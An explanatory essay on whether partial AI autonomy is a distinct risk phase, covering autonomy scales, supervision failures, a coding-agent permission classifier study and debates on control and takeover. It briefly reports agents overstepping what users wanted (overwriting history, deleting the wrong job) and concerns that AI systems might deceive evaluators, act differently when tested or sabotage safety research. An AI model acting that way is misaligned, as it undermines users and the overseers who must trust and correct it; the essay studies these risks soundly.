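# Whether a transitional period of partial AI autonomy poses distinct risks

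## What partial autonomy is and what would make it a separate risk phase

An AI system is partially autonomous when it chooses and carries out actions itself while a person still has the job of supervising it and stepping in. Systems with less autonomy are tools, such as a program that suggests the next line of code. They produce something only when somebody asks, and a person decides whether to use it. Systems with more autonomy run largely on their own. Much AI software is now partially autonomous, including coding agents that edit files and run commands, and browser agents that fill in forms and place orders.

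It is unclear whether partial autonomy poses a distinct risk. Risk might rise steadily as people give up control, or fall steadily as the systems improve, and in either case partial autonomy would just carry an intermediate level of risk. But risk might also be highest under partial autonomy, because the system acts far more often than a tool does and still makes mistakes, and the person assigned to catch them may have stopped looking closely.

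### Tools, agents and granted autonomy

An agent is an AI system equipped to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition, and the leading AI companies also define the term differently. OpenAI emphasizes independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), whereas Anthropic's criterion is whether the language model directs its own steps and tool use. A closely watched system can therefore meet Anthropic's definition without meeting OpenAI's.

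*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, includes a product only if it can reliably make at least three calls to other software without step-by-step instructions and can change things on a computer as well as read them. This threshold matters because an agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot often does it through a person who acts on its output, for instance by deploying malicious code that it generated.

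Granted autonomy is what a system may do without approval, which is separate from what it is able to do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scheme on this distinction. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice developers can make differently for the same model in the same surroundings.

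A programmer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can have it ask before every command or let the same model work on the same files for hours without asking. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, a terminal session starts by default in Manual mode, where the user reviews every action, and a keystroke switches it to a looser mode. One mode allows file edits without asking. In auto mode, an automated classifier vets actions that would otherwise go to the user, and another mode skips nearly all prompts. The surrounding program enforces these limits, and Anthropic explains that written instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode is available on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which can also run in Manual mode.

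Keeping ability and permission apart is hard, and Feng and colleagues' own proposal for measuring autonomy confuses them. They would run an agent on a set of tasks first with no help, then with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who gives advice, and so on until the agent's success rate reaches a threshold. They would then assign the agent a level based on the least help it needed, which measures its ability. A company could rate an agent at the top level by this method and still require approval for every step it takes.

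Reach is distinct from both capability and granted autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator. It may run unsupervised in the background all day and still have very little power to affect anything. They call this a difference in agency. Roughly, capability determines how often a system errs, granted autonomy determines how much it does before anyone checks, and reach determines how bad an error can be. The three can vary separately, so a more autonomous system is not necessarily riskier.

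### Scales of autonomy

Graduated scales of automation began in underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and mechanical arms, and set out ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine doing the whole task without help or direction. The practical interest at the time was in the middle of this range, in what engineers call supervisory control. A machine with its own sensors and computer acts alone for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally intervenes. Engineers at MIT were building an arm of this kind, which an operator could program to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box. The operator could take over mid-task by pulling on the control stick, but this posed a special problem because the stick's position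 no longer matched the arm's.

The best-known scale of automation today is the one for cars. SAE International's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. According to Choi's *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*, the driver remains in charge through Level 2, while from Level 3 upward the system performs the complete driving task. Level 3 is the awkward case because the car drives itself but still needs a person in reserve. Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* (2021) lists the role of this "fallback-ready user" among the points that the 2021 revision clarified.

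Feng and colleagues define the levels of their scale for software agents by what the user still has to do. They illustrate the scale with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At the first level the user is an operator, who searches and plans while the agent suggests queries or summarizes a report on demand. At the second level the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The agent might read reports while the user analyzes data, and the user can take over any part at any time. At the third level the user is a consultant and has less control. The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences or expertise, and the user can request changes but may be unable to take over directly. At the fourth level the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck,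 needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At the fifth level the user is an observer, who can only view activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

Partial autonomy corresponds to the second, third and fourth of these levels, and to Levels 2 and 3 on the driving scale. The boundaries are not sharp, since even an off-switch provides a little supervision.

Claude Code's modes range from about the second to the fourth level of Feng and colleagues' scale. Manual mode requires approval before actions, as the first level does, but the agent does much of its own planning and the user can rewrite its work at will, so the second level fits better. Approving file edits in advance moves it toward the third level, and Auto mode belongs at about the fourth. Even the mode that skips nearly all prompts falls short of a strict reading of the fifth level, because the user can still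 change modes mid-session, which an observer at that level could not do. Other coding agents cover a narrower range. Based on the versions public in June 2025, Feng and colleagues put GitHub's Copilot Agent at the third level and Cognition's Devin at the fourth.

### What would count as a separate phase

A risk phase is a stretch of autonomy, or of time, whose risk differs in size or in kind from what comes before and after it. Risk may rise throughout as autonomy increases. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses this pattern in a scoring scheme for organizations, rating the first two of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels as low risk, the next two as medium and the last as high. That is a reasonable rule for a cautious risk officer, but it is not a measurement. Risk may also fall throughout, as one would expect wherever the machine is already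 more reliable than the person it takes over from. Or it may rise and then fall, peaking somewhere in the middle.

Only the last of these makes the size of the risk a reason to treat the middle as a separate phase. If risk climbs steeply through the middle but keeps climbing afterward, full autonomy is more dangerous still. The practical advice also depends on whether risk peaks or keeps rising. If it keeps rising, each further grant of autonomy needs its own justification, and stopping halfway is safer than going on. If it peaks in the middle, stopping halfway may be the worst choice, and there is a case for adding extra, temporary protections in the middle or for skipping it.

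Partial autonomy could also qualify as a separate risk phase if it had a kind of failure that occurs with neither tools nor fully autonomous systems. The clearest candidate is handover, in which a system gets into difficulty and passes control to a person who has not been following. This cannot happen with a tool, because the person never gave up control, or with a fully autonomous system, because there is nobody to receive it. Careless approval is a weaker candidate. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users at their fourth level, but a person can also paste in a tool's output unread, so partial autonomy at most makes this failure more common. A failure found only under partial autonomy would matter even if total harm did not peak during that phase, because improving tools or fully autonomous systems would not prevent it.

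Evidence could also show that risk dips at intermediate levels of autonomy. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment on a control task shared between operator and computer, examined the idea that intermediate levels keep people involved, so they don't have to re-enter a process they have lost track of. Partial autonomy could then reduce that risk, but this depends on what the person is left to do, which can range from active collaboration to tedious approval under the same label.

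### A range, not a date

Autonomy advances unevenly across products and tasks, rather than in a single stretch of years that everyone passes through together, as the phrase "transitional period" suggests. Using a cutoff at the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues placed chat-first assistants at levels 1 to 3 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms spanned the scale because people built workflows with the AI's help at level 1 or 2, and the finished workflows then ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. A single chat product could operate at level 1 for an ordinary question and at level 3 or above for a long research task.

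Other industries reached partial autonomy much earlier. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation over the preceding fifteen years had created more and more jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Some fields may stay partially autonomous for decades. A Claude Code user can raise and lower the tool's autonomy across most of the range in an afternoon.

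Even if risk is highest at intermediate levels of autonomy, this would create a dangerous period of history only if many fields, or a few with very high stakes, were at those levels at about the same time.

### The arithmetic of a peak

A simple formula shows what each shape requires:

expected harm per day = actions × error rate × share of errors not caught × harm per error

Actions are the number of things the system does in a day. The error rate is the fraction of those actions that are wrong, and the share not caught is the fraction of wrong actions that nobody stops or reverses in time. The numbers in the table are invented, and the harm of each uncaught error is set at 1.

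| Stage | Actions per day | Error rate | Share not caught | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 100 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Partial autonomy | 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 16 |
| Mature system | 10,000 | 0.01% | 100% | 1 |
| Mature system, less reliable | 10,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 50 |

The tool makes five errors a day, and its user catches 90% of them. The partly autonomous system is more accurate but does ten times as much work, so it makes twenty errors a day, and its supervisor catches only one in five. The mature system makes one error a day and has no supervisor to catch it. Harm, measured in uncaught errors per day, therefore rises from 0.5 with the tool to 16 under partial autonomy, then falls to 1 with the mature system.

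Weak supervision accounts for most of the harm in the middle stage. If the supervisor had still caught nine errors in ten at that stage, harm would have been 2, which is still the highest of the three figures but hardly enough to justify a policy.

The last row changes only the mature system's error rate, to 0.5%. That is still a quarter of the partly autonomous system's rate, but it means fifty errors a day, and daily harm now rises at every stage, from 0.5 to 16 to 50, instead of peaking in the middle. Per action, the middle stage is still the most harmful, at 0.016 compared with 0.005 for both the tool and this mature system. The per-action figure is useful to somebody deciding whether to hand over a single task. For the question of a risk phase, the daily total is a better guide, because society has to live with all the actions and the growth in their number is a large part of what autonomy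 brings.

The formula is crude because it treats errors as independent, whereas in a long task one early mistake can spoil every later step. It also uses averages, which a single disaster can dominate. Finally, its terms affect one another. When a system makes fewer errors, people give it harder and more consequential work, which raises the error rate and the harm per error again.

It does, however, give a condition for harm to fall after the middle stage. Between that stage and the mature one, actions grow tenfold and the share of errors that go uncaught rises by a quarter, so harm falls only if the error rate drops by a factor of more than 12.5, from 2% to below 0.16%. The rate must drop further if the stakes also rise. Suppose the mature system has an error rate of 0.01%, but its owners trust it enough to give it access to bank accounts and power stations, so each error does twenty times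 the damage. Harm is then 20 a day, and the peak in the middle disappears again. The middle stage is the most dangerous only if the error rate later falls by enough to outweigh the growth in actions and stakes and the decline in human checking.

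## Competing accounts of how risk changes as autonomy grows

Nobody has measured how error rates and stakes change across the whole range of autonomy. Writers on AI have instead made broad arguments about where the technology is going, each implying a different relationship between autonomy and risk. These arguments are hard to compare because some are about autonomy itself, while others are about capability or the passage of time.

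### Risk that keeps rising

The simplest view is that the more control people give up, the more can go wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues defend it in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), using a scale of five levels based on how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level the model picks between branches of the program, at the third it chooses which functions to run, and at the fourth it decides how many steps to take. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

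They then considered 14 values that people hope agents will serve or fear they will damage. For nine of these, including safety, privacy and security, they judged that risk grows with autonomy. For the other five, such as efficiency and equity, they thought more autonomy brings benefits as well as risks. On security, for example, they reasoned that developers control which code an agent can use at the first four levels, and so can stop it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes its own code can create breaches that no developer foresaw.

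Mitchell and colleagues base these judgments on product descriptions, industry surveys, news articles and earlier research, not on counts of incidents at each level. They also treat inaccuracy as inherited from the agent's underlying language model and amplified by autonomy. If the error rate stays constant while the number of unchecked actions grows, harm has to rise. The paper does not settle whether people will grant more autonomy to the same unreliable models or wait for better ones.

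The top level also overlaps with what counts here as partial autonomy. A coding agent that asks its user before running each command still writes new code and executes it. The paper's definition of full autonomy also requires the system to do this "beyond predefined constraints", which may exclude such an agent, but the boundary is unclear. Some of the danger that Mitchell and colleagues attribute to full autonomy may therefore arise under partial autonomy.

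They observe that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is right most of the time. This fits a risk that peaks in the middle better than one that rises steadily. An agent that failed every other task would keep its user alert, and one that almost never failed would do little harm to a user who had stopped checking. The risk would be greater between these extremes, where an agent fails too rarely to keep its user alert but often enough to do harm.

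The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI, also expects risk to keep rising, but for a different reason. In *The Problem*, it argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, because computers run faster than brains, developers can add hardware or redesign the software, and AI systems can help improve their successors. Its favorite example is the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

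If that pattern holds generally, the transitional period will be short, and events during it will matter much less than what follows. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively. In their argument, the transitional period still matters because it gives false reassurance. Developers make today's models behave by letting them fail, correcting them and trying again. MIRI expects that many of the problems of superintelligence will not appear in weaker systems, so developers would first encounter them in a system whose failure they could not survive.

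Go is a convenient example, though. Chess programs took decades to improve from the level of ordinary players to that of the world champion, and AI systems wrote useful code for years while good programmers were still better at it. The length of this middle period probably varies by task. A long one would give people more time both to learn from near-human systems and to be harmed by them.

### A dangerous passage

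A second group of writers expects risk to rise and then fall. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" that will test whether humanity is mature enough to handle it. The title comes from a scene in the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilization how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and that there is a "hugely better world on the other side".

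The idea is older than modern AI. Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) of a "time of perils" that only some civilizations survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the next few centuries may be the most dangerous in human history, after which people could spread to other planets and become much harder to wipe out. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord dated the start of the dangerous period to the first atomic bomb test in 1945. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with AI as the largest contributor, and thought that humanity would either reduce the risk or not survive for long.

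David Thorstad, another philosopher, pointed out in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) how much this account depends on risk falling later. If every century of human survival has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × v to that total, whatever the value of r. Even eliminating this century's risk adds only the value of one extra century, because the same risk returns in every later century.

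If risk drops after this century to a lower level s and stays there, the gain becomes f × v × r/s. With a risk of 20% now and 0.1% per century later, the gain is 200 times as large as before. Most of the value of getting through the dangerous period therefore depends on the assumption that risk will fall and stay low, which a high estimate of present risk does not support. Thorstad examined several reasons to expect a lasting drop, including growing wealth, growing wisdom and the settlement of space, and found none of them strong enough.

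His objection also applies to AI on a shorter timescale. Evidence that agents are dangerous now, because they still make mistakes and people have stopped checking, supports the rising part of the curve but not the later fall. Amodei does offer a reason to expect a fall, which is that companies and governments will do the necessary work, but then the risk would fall because of that work, and greater autonomy alone would not reduce it.

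It is also doubtful that his passage is the same as partial autonomy. The "powerful AI" that worries him is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and he imagines millions of copies of it working at 10 to 100 times human speed. It can complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks alone, "asking for clarification as necessary". That is about the fourth level on the scale of Feng and colleagues, so the danger he describes begins near the upper end of partial autonomy.

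Most of the risks on Amodei's list have causes other than an inattentive supervisor. He worries that AI systems might pursue goals of their own, although he rejects the claim that training must make them seek power. He also worries that terrorists could use perfectly obedient systems to kill on a large scale, that a dictator or a company could use them to seize power, and that they could put huge numbers of people out of work. Better supervision of each agent would not prevent these last three risks, because the agents may be doing exactly what the person in charge asked. In Amodei's account, risk rises because AI becomes powerful before society is ready for it, and falls if society catches up.

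### No separate phase

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that there is such a transitional period. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, and to spread as they did, over decades and at a different pace in each industry. They argue that risks arise when people deploy a system, so a sudden improvement in the technology need not suddenly increase the danger.

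Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on consequential decisions comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They give safety as a major reason, since complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. They add that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not let an unproven car learn from its crashes. Factories also gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, but that delay lasted until their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

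If institutions withhold autonomy until a system has proved reliable, the period of partial autonomy need not be especially dangerous. But one of the essay's own examples suggests that even cautious, regulated institutions may not wait that long. Hospitals bought and deployed a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of the inputs in those tests was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model's predictions relied partly on the judgment of the doctors it was supposed to warn.

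The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI rapidly speeding up its own development, replied that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. Doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their employers' approval. The group cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and says nothing in particular stops AI companies from using their newest models immediately.

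In a September 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures show little about what people use the systems for. A survey by the American Medical Association also found that most doctors used AI, but the uses it counted included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This reply works well for doctors but less well for software agents, since the survey by Staufer and colleagues placed browser agents at the top two levels of autonomy by the end of 2025. Ordering groceries is much less serious than treating patients, though, and AI as Normal Technology would predict this difference between trivial and serious tasks.

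The two camps agree on more than their reputations suggest, since neither predicts a sudden jump. The AI Futures Project's curves are continuous but become very steep, and change that steep can still be dangerous. The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, in laws, customs and the time real-world experiments take, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede in *AI as Normal Technology* that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself recursively.

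In one respect, *AI as Normal Technology* makes the period of partial autonomy more important. It expects people to stay in control of advanced AI, with this work taking up a growing share of human labor. Partial autonomy would then be the normal condition for a long time, with no later stage to follow, and safety would depend on effective auditing and monitoring. The paper says that keeping such systems under control does not seem especially hard, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks these methods suit only the early part of the transition, when AI is still close to human ability.

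### Influence that drains away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that, unlike those in the accounts above, does not depend on something going wrong or someone misusing the technology. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, the institutions can keep running while ordinary people lose influence over them.

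A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from companies that run AI systems, it would have less reason to do so, as happens in some countries that rely on oil. People could still vote, but they could no longer strike or refuse to serve, and those threats have often made votes count. The changes also reinforce one another, because a company that gains from automation can spend some of the profits lobbying for laws that favor more automation.

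In Kulveit and colleagues' account, risk rises as autonomy grows, with no peak and no obvious threshold. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it, because the AI system is cheaper or better than the person it replaces. More reliable systems cause less harm through errors, but they make this problem worse because people hand over more to a system that works. Errors would therefore fall steadily even as the risk grew.

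The argument from Kulveit and colleagues is weakest in assuming that people would not use AI to protect their position. Citizens could have capable AI advisers, and they could vote for a share in the profits from AI while their votes still carried weight. Whether they would do so is a political question that can't be settled by showing that AI systems have a low error rate. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the period of partial autonomy matters because people still have enough influence then to set the terms, and they may not have it later.

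### The middle as an opportunity

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about the same period. In *AI for AI Safety* (2025), he describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to contribute a great deal to safety but not to overpower humanity. People could then use large numbers of them to make the next systems safe, measure how dangerous new systems are, and help governments and companies hold back development where necessary. He sees a race between two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up AI progress and another in which it speeds up the work that keeps that progress safe.

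This implies that risk during the period of partial autonomy could be acceptable, or even low, and that what people do in that period largely determines the risk afterward. It also gives people a reason to slow down once the period begins, whereas they would have a reason to hurry through it if risk peaked then.

Carlsmith defines his sweet spot by what AI systems can do, but people cannot benefit from those capabilities without also granting the systems autonomy. A safety researcher who approves every step of an AI assistant's work will not get much more done than before. To work much faster, researchers have to let many agents run experiments for hours and then trust a summary of the results. Doing so would expose AI developers to the supervision failures that make partial autonomy look dangerous, and their mistakes could affect everyone else.

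MIRI calls plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AI unsound, arguing that alignment research is complex enough to make such systems hazardous. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that AI systems might sabotage the work, or that people might be unable to tell good research from bad. The AI Futures Project takes a position somewhere between the two. In its scenario, mediocre controls help humanity survive long enough to muddle through, but the group does not expect them to hold against much more capable AI.

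Whether a period of partial autonomy offers a chance to reduce risk may depend on how long it lasts. Several years with AI systems that could do most safety research but could not take over would be very different from a few weeks with them. People who expect the shortest period tend to see the least opportunity in it, and they may be right, because it takes time to discover that a promising result is wrong.

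### The argument for a separate phase

None of these accounts states the case for a peak at partial autonomy in full. Put together from their parts, it needs three premises:

1. Human supervision weakens before systems are reliable enough to do without it.
2. People cannot see this in time to correct it.
3. Reliability, or people's ability to check the work, later catches up.

If supervision remained effective until systems no longer needed it, the period of partial autonomy would pose no distinct risk. If people noticed early enough that the checks were failing, they would repair them or reduce the systems' autonomy. If neither reliability nor checking ever caught up with growing autonomy, risk would keep rising, as Mitchell and colleagues expect.

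The best objection to the claim that supervision weakens early is that people control the pace. A hospital or a bank can refuse to let an agent act alone until it has passed enough tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor find that institutions have usually been slow to adopt complex models where errors do serious harm. Supervision also held in 1980, when American warning computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Mitchell and colleagues recount that bomber crews ran to their stations, but people compared the alert with other warning systems and found that it was false. Those people had independent evidence and strong reason to check it. Most people have less of both when an agent asks for permission to edit a file. The claim is therefore plausible for quick, repetitive approvals but doubtful for rare decisions that everyone knows to be grave.

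Partly autonomous systems ought to give plenty of warning in time, because they make many small mistakes and somebody usually notices a deleted file or a wrong order. Societies have learned from accidents like this before, without anyone having to predict them. The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading seems to have played a part, led to new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too sharply.

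One reply is that the sepsis tool passed its developer's tests and failed only in use, so people may learn of a problem only after it has harmed someone. A second reply, from MIRI, is that the first AI systems to attempt something like deceiving their evaluators do it badly, which leads some observers to dismiss the behavior as harmless. Amodei is far more optimistic than MIRI but shares part of this concern, because models can behave differently in testing and in use. Still, hidden misbehavior is a greater worry with very capable systems than with the agents that most people supervise today. For ordinary errors, the premise requires only that the supervisor who has stopped looking is the person who would have noticed them.

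The third premise is the weakest, and Thorstad's objection applies directly to it. Engineers have made many machines more dependable, so it is reasonable to expect the error rate to fall, but growth in the number of actions and their stakes can offset this. Checking may also improve if AI systems can review each other's work, though people would then need to trust the reviewers. In the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe, a society might have perfectly reliable systems but be unable to change their purpose.

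Only the claim that risk peaks needs this third premise. The handover problem would still be specific to partial autonomy even if risk kept rising after the transitional period.

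## How human supervision weakens as more of the work is automated

The idea that human supervision weakens before a machine can do without it long predates AI agents, and comes from people who studied chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. When a machine is usually right, the person watching it sees little worth noticing and stops looking closely. The person also gets out of practice, because the machine now does the work. When the person finally has to step in, the problem is probably one that the machine's designers did not know how to automate.

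In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them from the system, but leave them every task the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary set of duties and little support. Their main duties are to watch the automatic controller and take over if it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

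### Attention

Bainbridge, citing vigilance research from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that automatic alarms have to do the monitoring, but then someone must notice when an alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

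In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on takeoff at Detroit because the crew had not set its flaps and slats correctly. Only one person on board survived. According to Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, the crew relied on an automatic warning system instead of checking the settings themselves, and the system failed.

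*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation makes people check less. In the study, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

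After about 20 minutes, people working with the constant automated routine were much worse at catching its failures than people whose automated routine kept changing. This decline is automation complacency, in which people check a system less because it has usually been right.

The clear contrast was between steady and changing reliability, and the steady category included a routine that was consistently poor. People may relax when they think they know what a machine will do, even if it is not very good. This differs a little from the usual explanation, that good machines make people careless. AI agents are often erratic, handling a hard task well and then failing at an easy one, so they could keep their users more alert than a predictable machine would.

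Complacency also depended on having other things to do. Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, and changes in reliability made no difference. That is reassuring for someone who only has to watch one screen for half an hour, but most people who supervise software agents delegate work so that they can do something else in the meantime.

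Careful checking also adds work. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. People who stop checking do so partly to avoid this extra work, and if the machine is nearly always right, they may be right to stop most of the time.

### A test with a coding agent

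Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest recent test of this kind. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect, and the vendor recorded what each tester did.

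Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
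| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the human tester and the classifier had both been able to veto each command, they would have stopped 943 of them. The tester would have added 6 to the 937 the classifier caught, raising the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier would have added 800 to the 143 the tester caught.

The testers did especially badly on the commands that the classifier missed. They caught about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, one would expect them to catch about 16 of its 116 misses, but they caught 6. Some of the commands were probably hard for anyone to recognize as dangerous.

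Testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout. This looks like complacency, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have read less carefully from the start.

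Fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Perhaps they had learned to click through prompts long before the study, or did not understand the commands well enough to judge them. If they did not understand the commands, rest breaks and shorter sessions would help very little.

The 13.6% may not match the rate for ordinary users. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. The testers worked in an environment made for the study and had no code of their own to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual or more intent on finishing the coding task. Developers working on their own company's database might read a deletion command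 much more closely.

Blocking every action would also produce a high block rate, so the comparison needs a false alarm rate. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones from the company's employees.

The same post shows that the classifier does worse on more realistic dangers. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users have an obvious advantage here because they know what they meant, but only if they read the agent's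 request for approval. Anthropic advised against using auto mode to replace careful human review of critical infrastructure, and in its August announcement it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

Some evidence also comes from real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model did the grading, and users chose their own mode, which may have depended on the work they were doing. The comparison suggests that manual approval let many harmful actions through, but it cannot show how much auto mode would have helped the same people.

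### Plans and single commands

People reject some of what agents propose. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action.

The 39% shows that many of the same users will read and object when the agent asks about something they have an opinion on. A plan is in ordinary language and comes up less often than a command, and the user usually knows better than anyone whether it serves the purpose. The gap does not prove that people are thirteen times better at catching mistakes in plans. Most single requests are for harmless commands, so a low rejection rate may be correct, and a plan gives users much more to dislike, including matters of taste.

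Reviewing plans instead of commands would still miss some of the most damaging errors. Anthropic describes a case in which a user told an agent to cancel a job. The agent could not tell which job the user meant, so it picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The plan to cancel a job matched the user's request, and the mistake was only in the command.

How much supervision weakens therefore depends on what the system gives people to review. Two agents with the same granted autonomy could be supervised very differently if one sends a stream of shell commands and the other asks a few questions about the goal.

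### Losing track of the work

A supervisor who sees the warning must still understand what is going on. Psychologists call this situation awareness, which includes perceiving the state of a system, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

People who operate a machine by hand build up this knowledge as they work. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If an automatic controller suddenly fails, the person taking over doesn't have that time, and must either act on very little information or wait while they work out what has happened.

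Automation can also hide a problem until it becomes severe. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in which an engine gradually failed. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not realize anything was wrong. When it stopped compensating, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge had warned that automation could camouflage failures in this way, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A coding agent could create a similar problem by repeatedly working around a faulty component without telling anyone.

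Endsley and Kiris tested the loss of awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommended a choice. Endsley and Kiris distinguished five levels of automation, according to a review of aviation automation by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. The levels were no automation, a program that only advised, one that needed the person's consent to act, one that acted unless the person objected, and full automation.

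When the expert system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. They had seen the relevant information but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively following the system's solution. People who kept more control lost less awareness, so those using intermediate levels of automation did better than those using the highest level.

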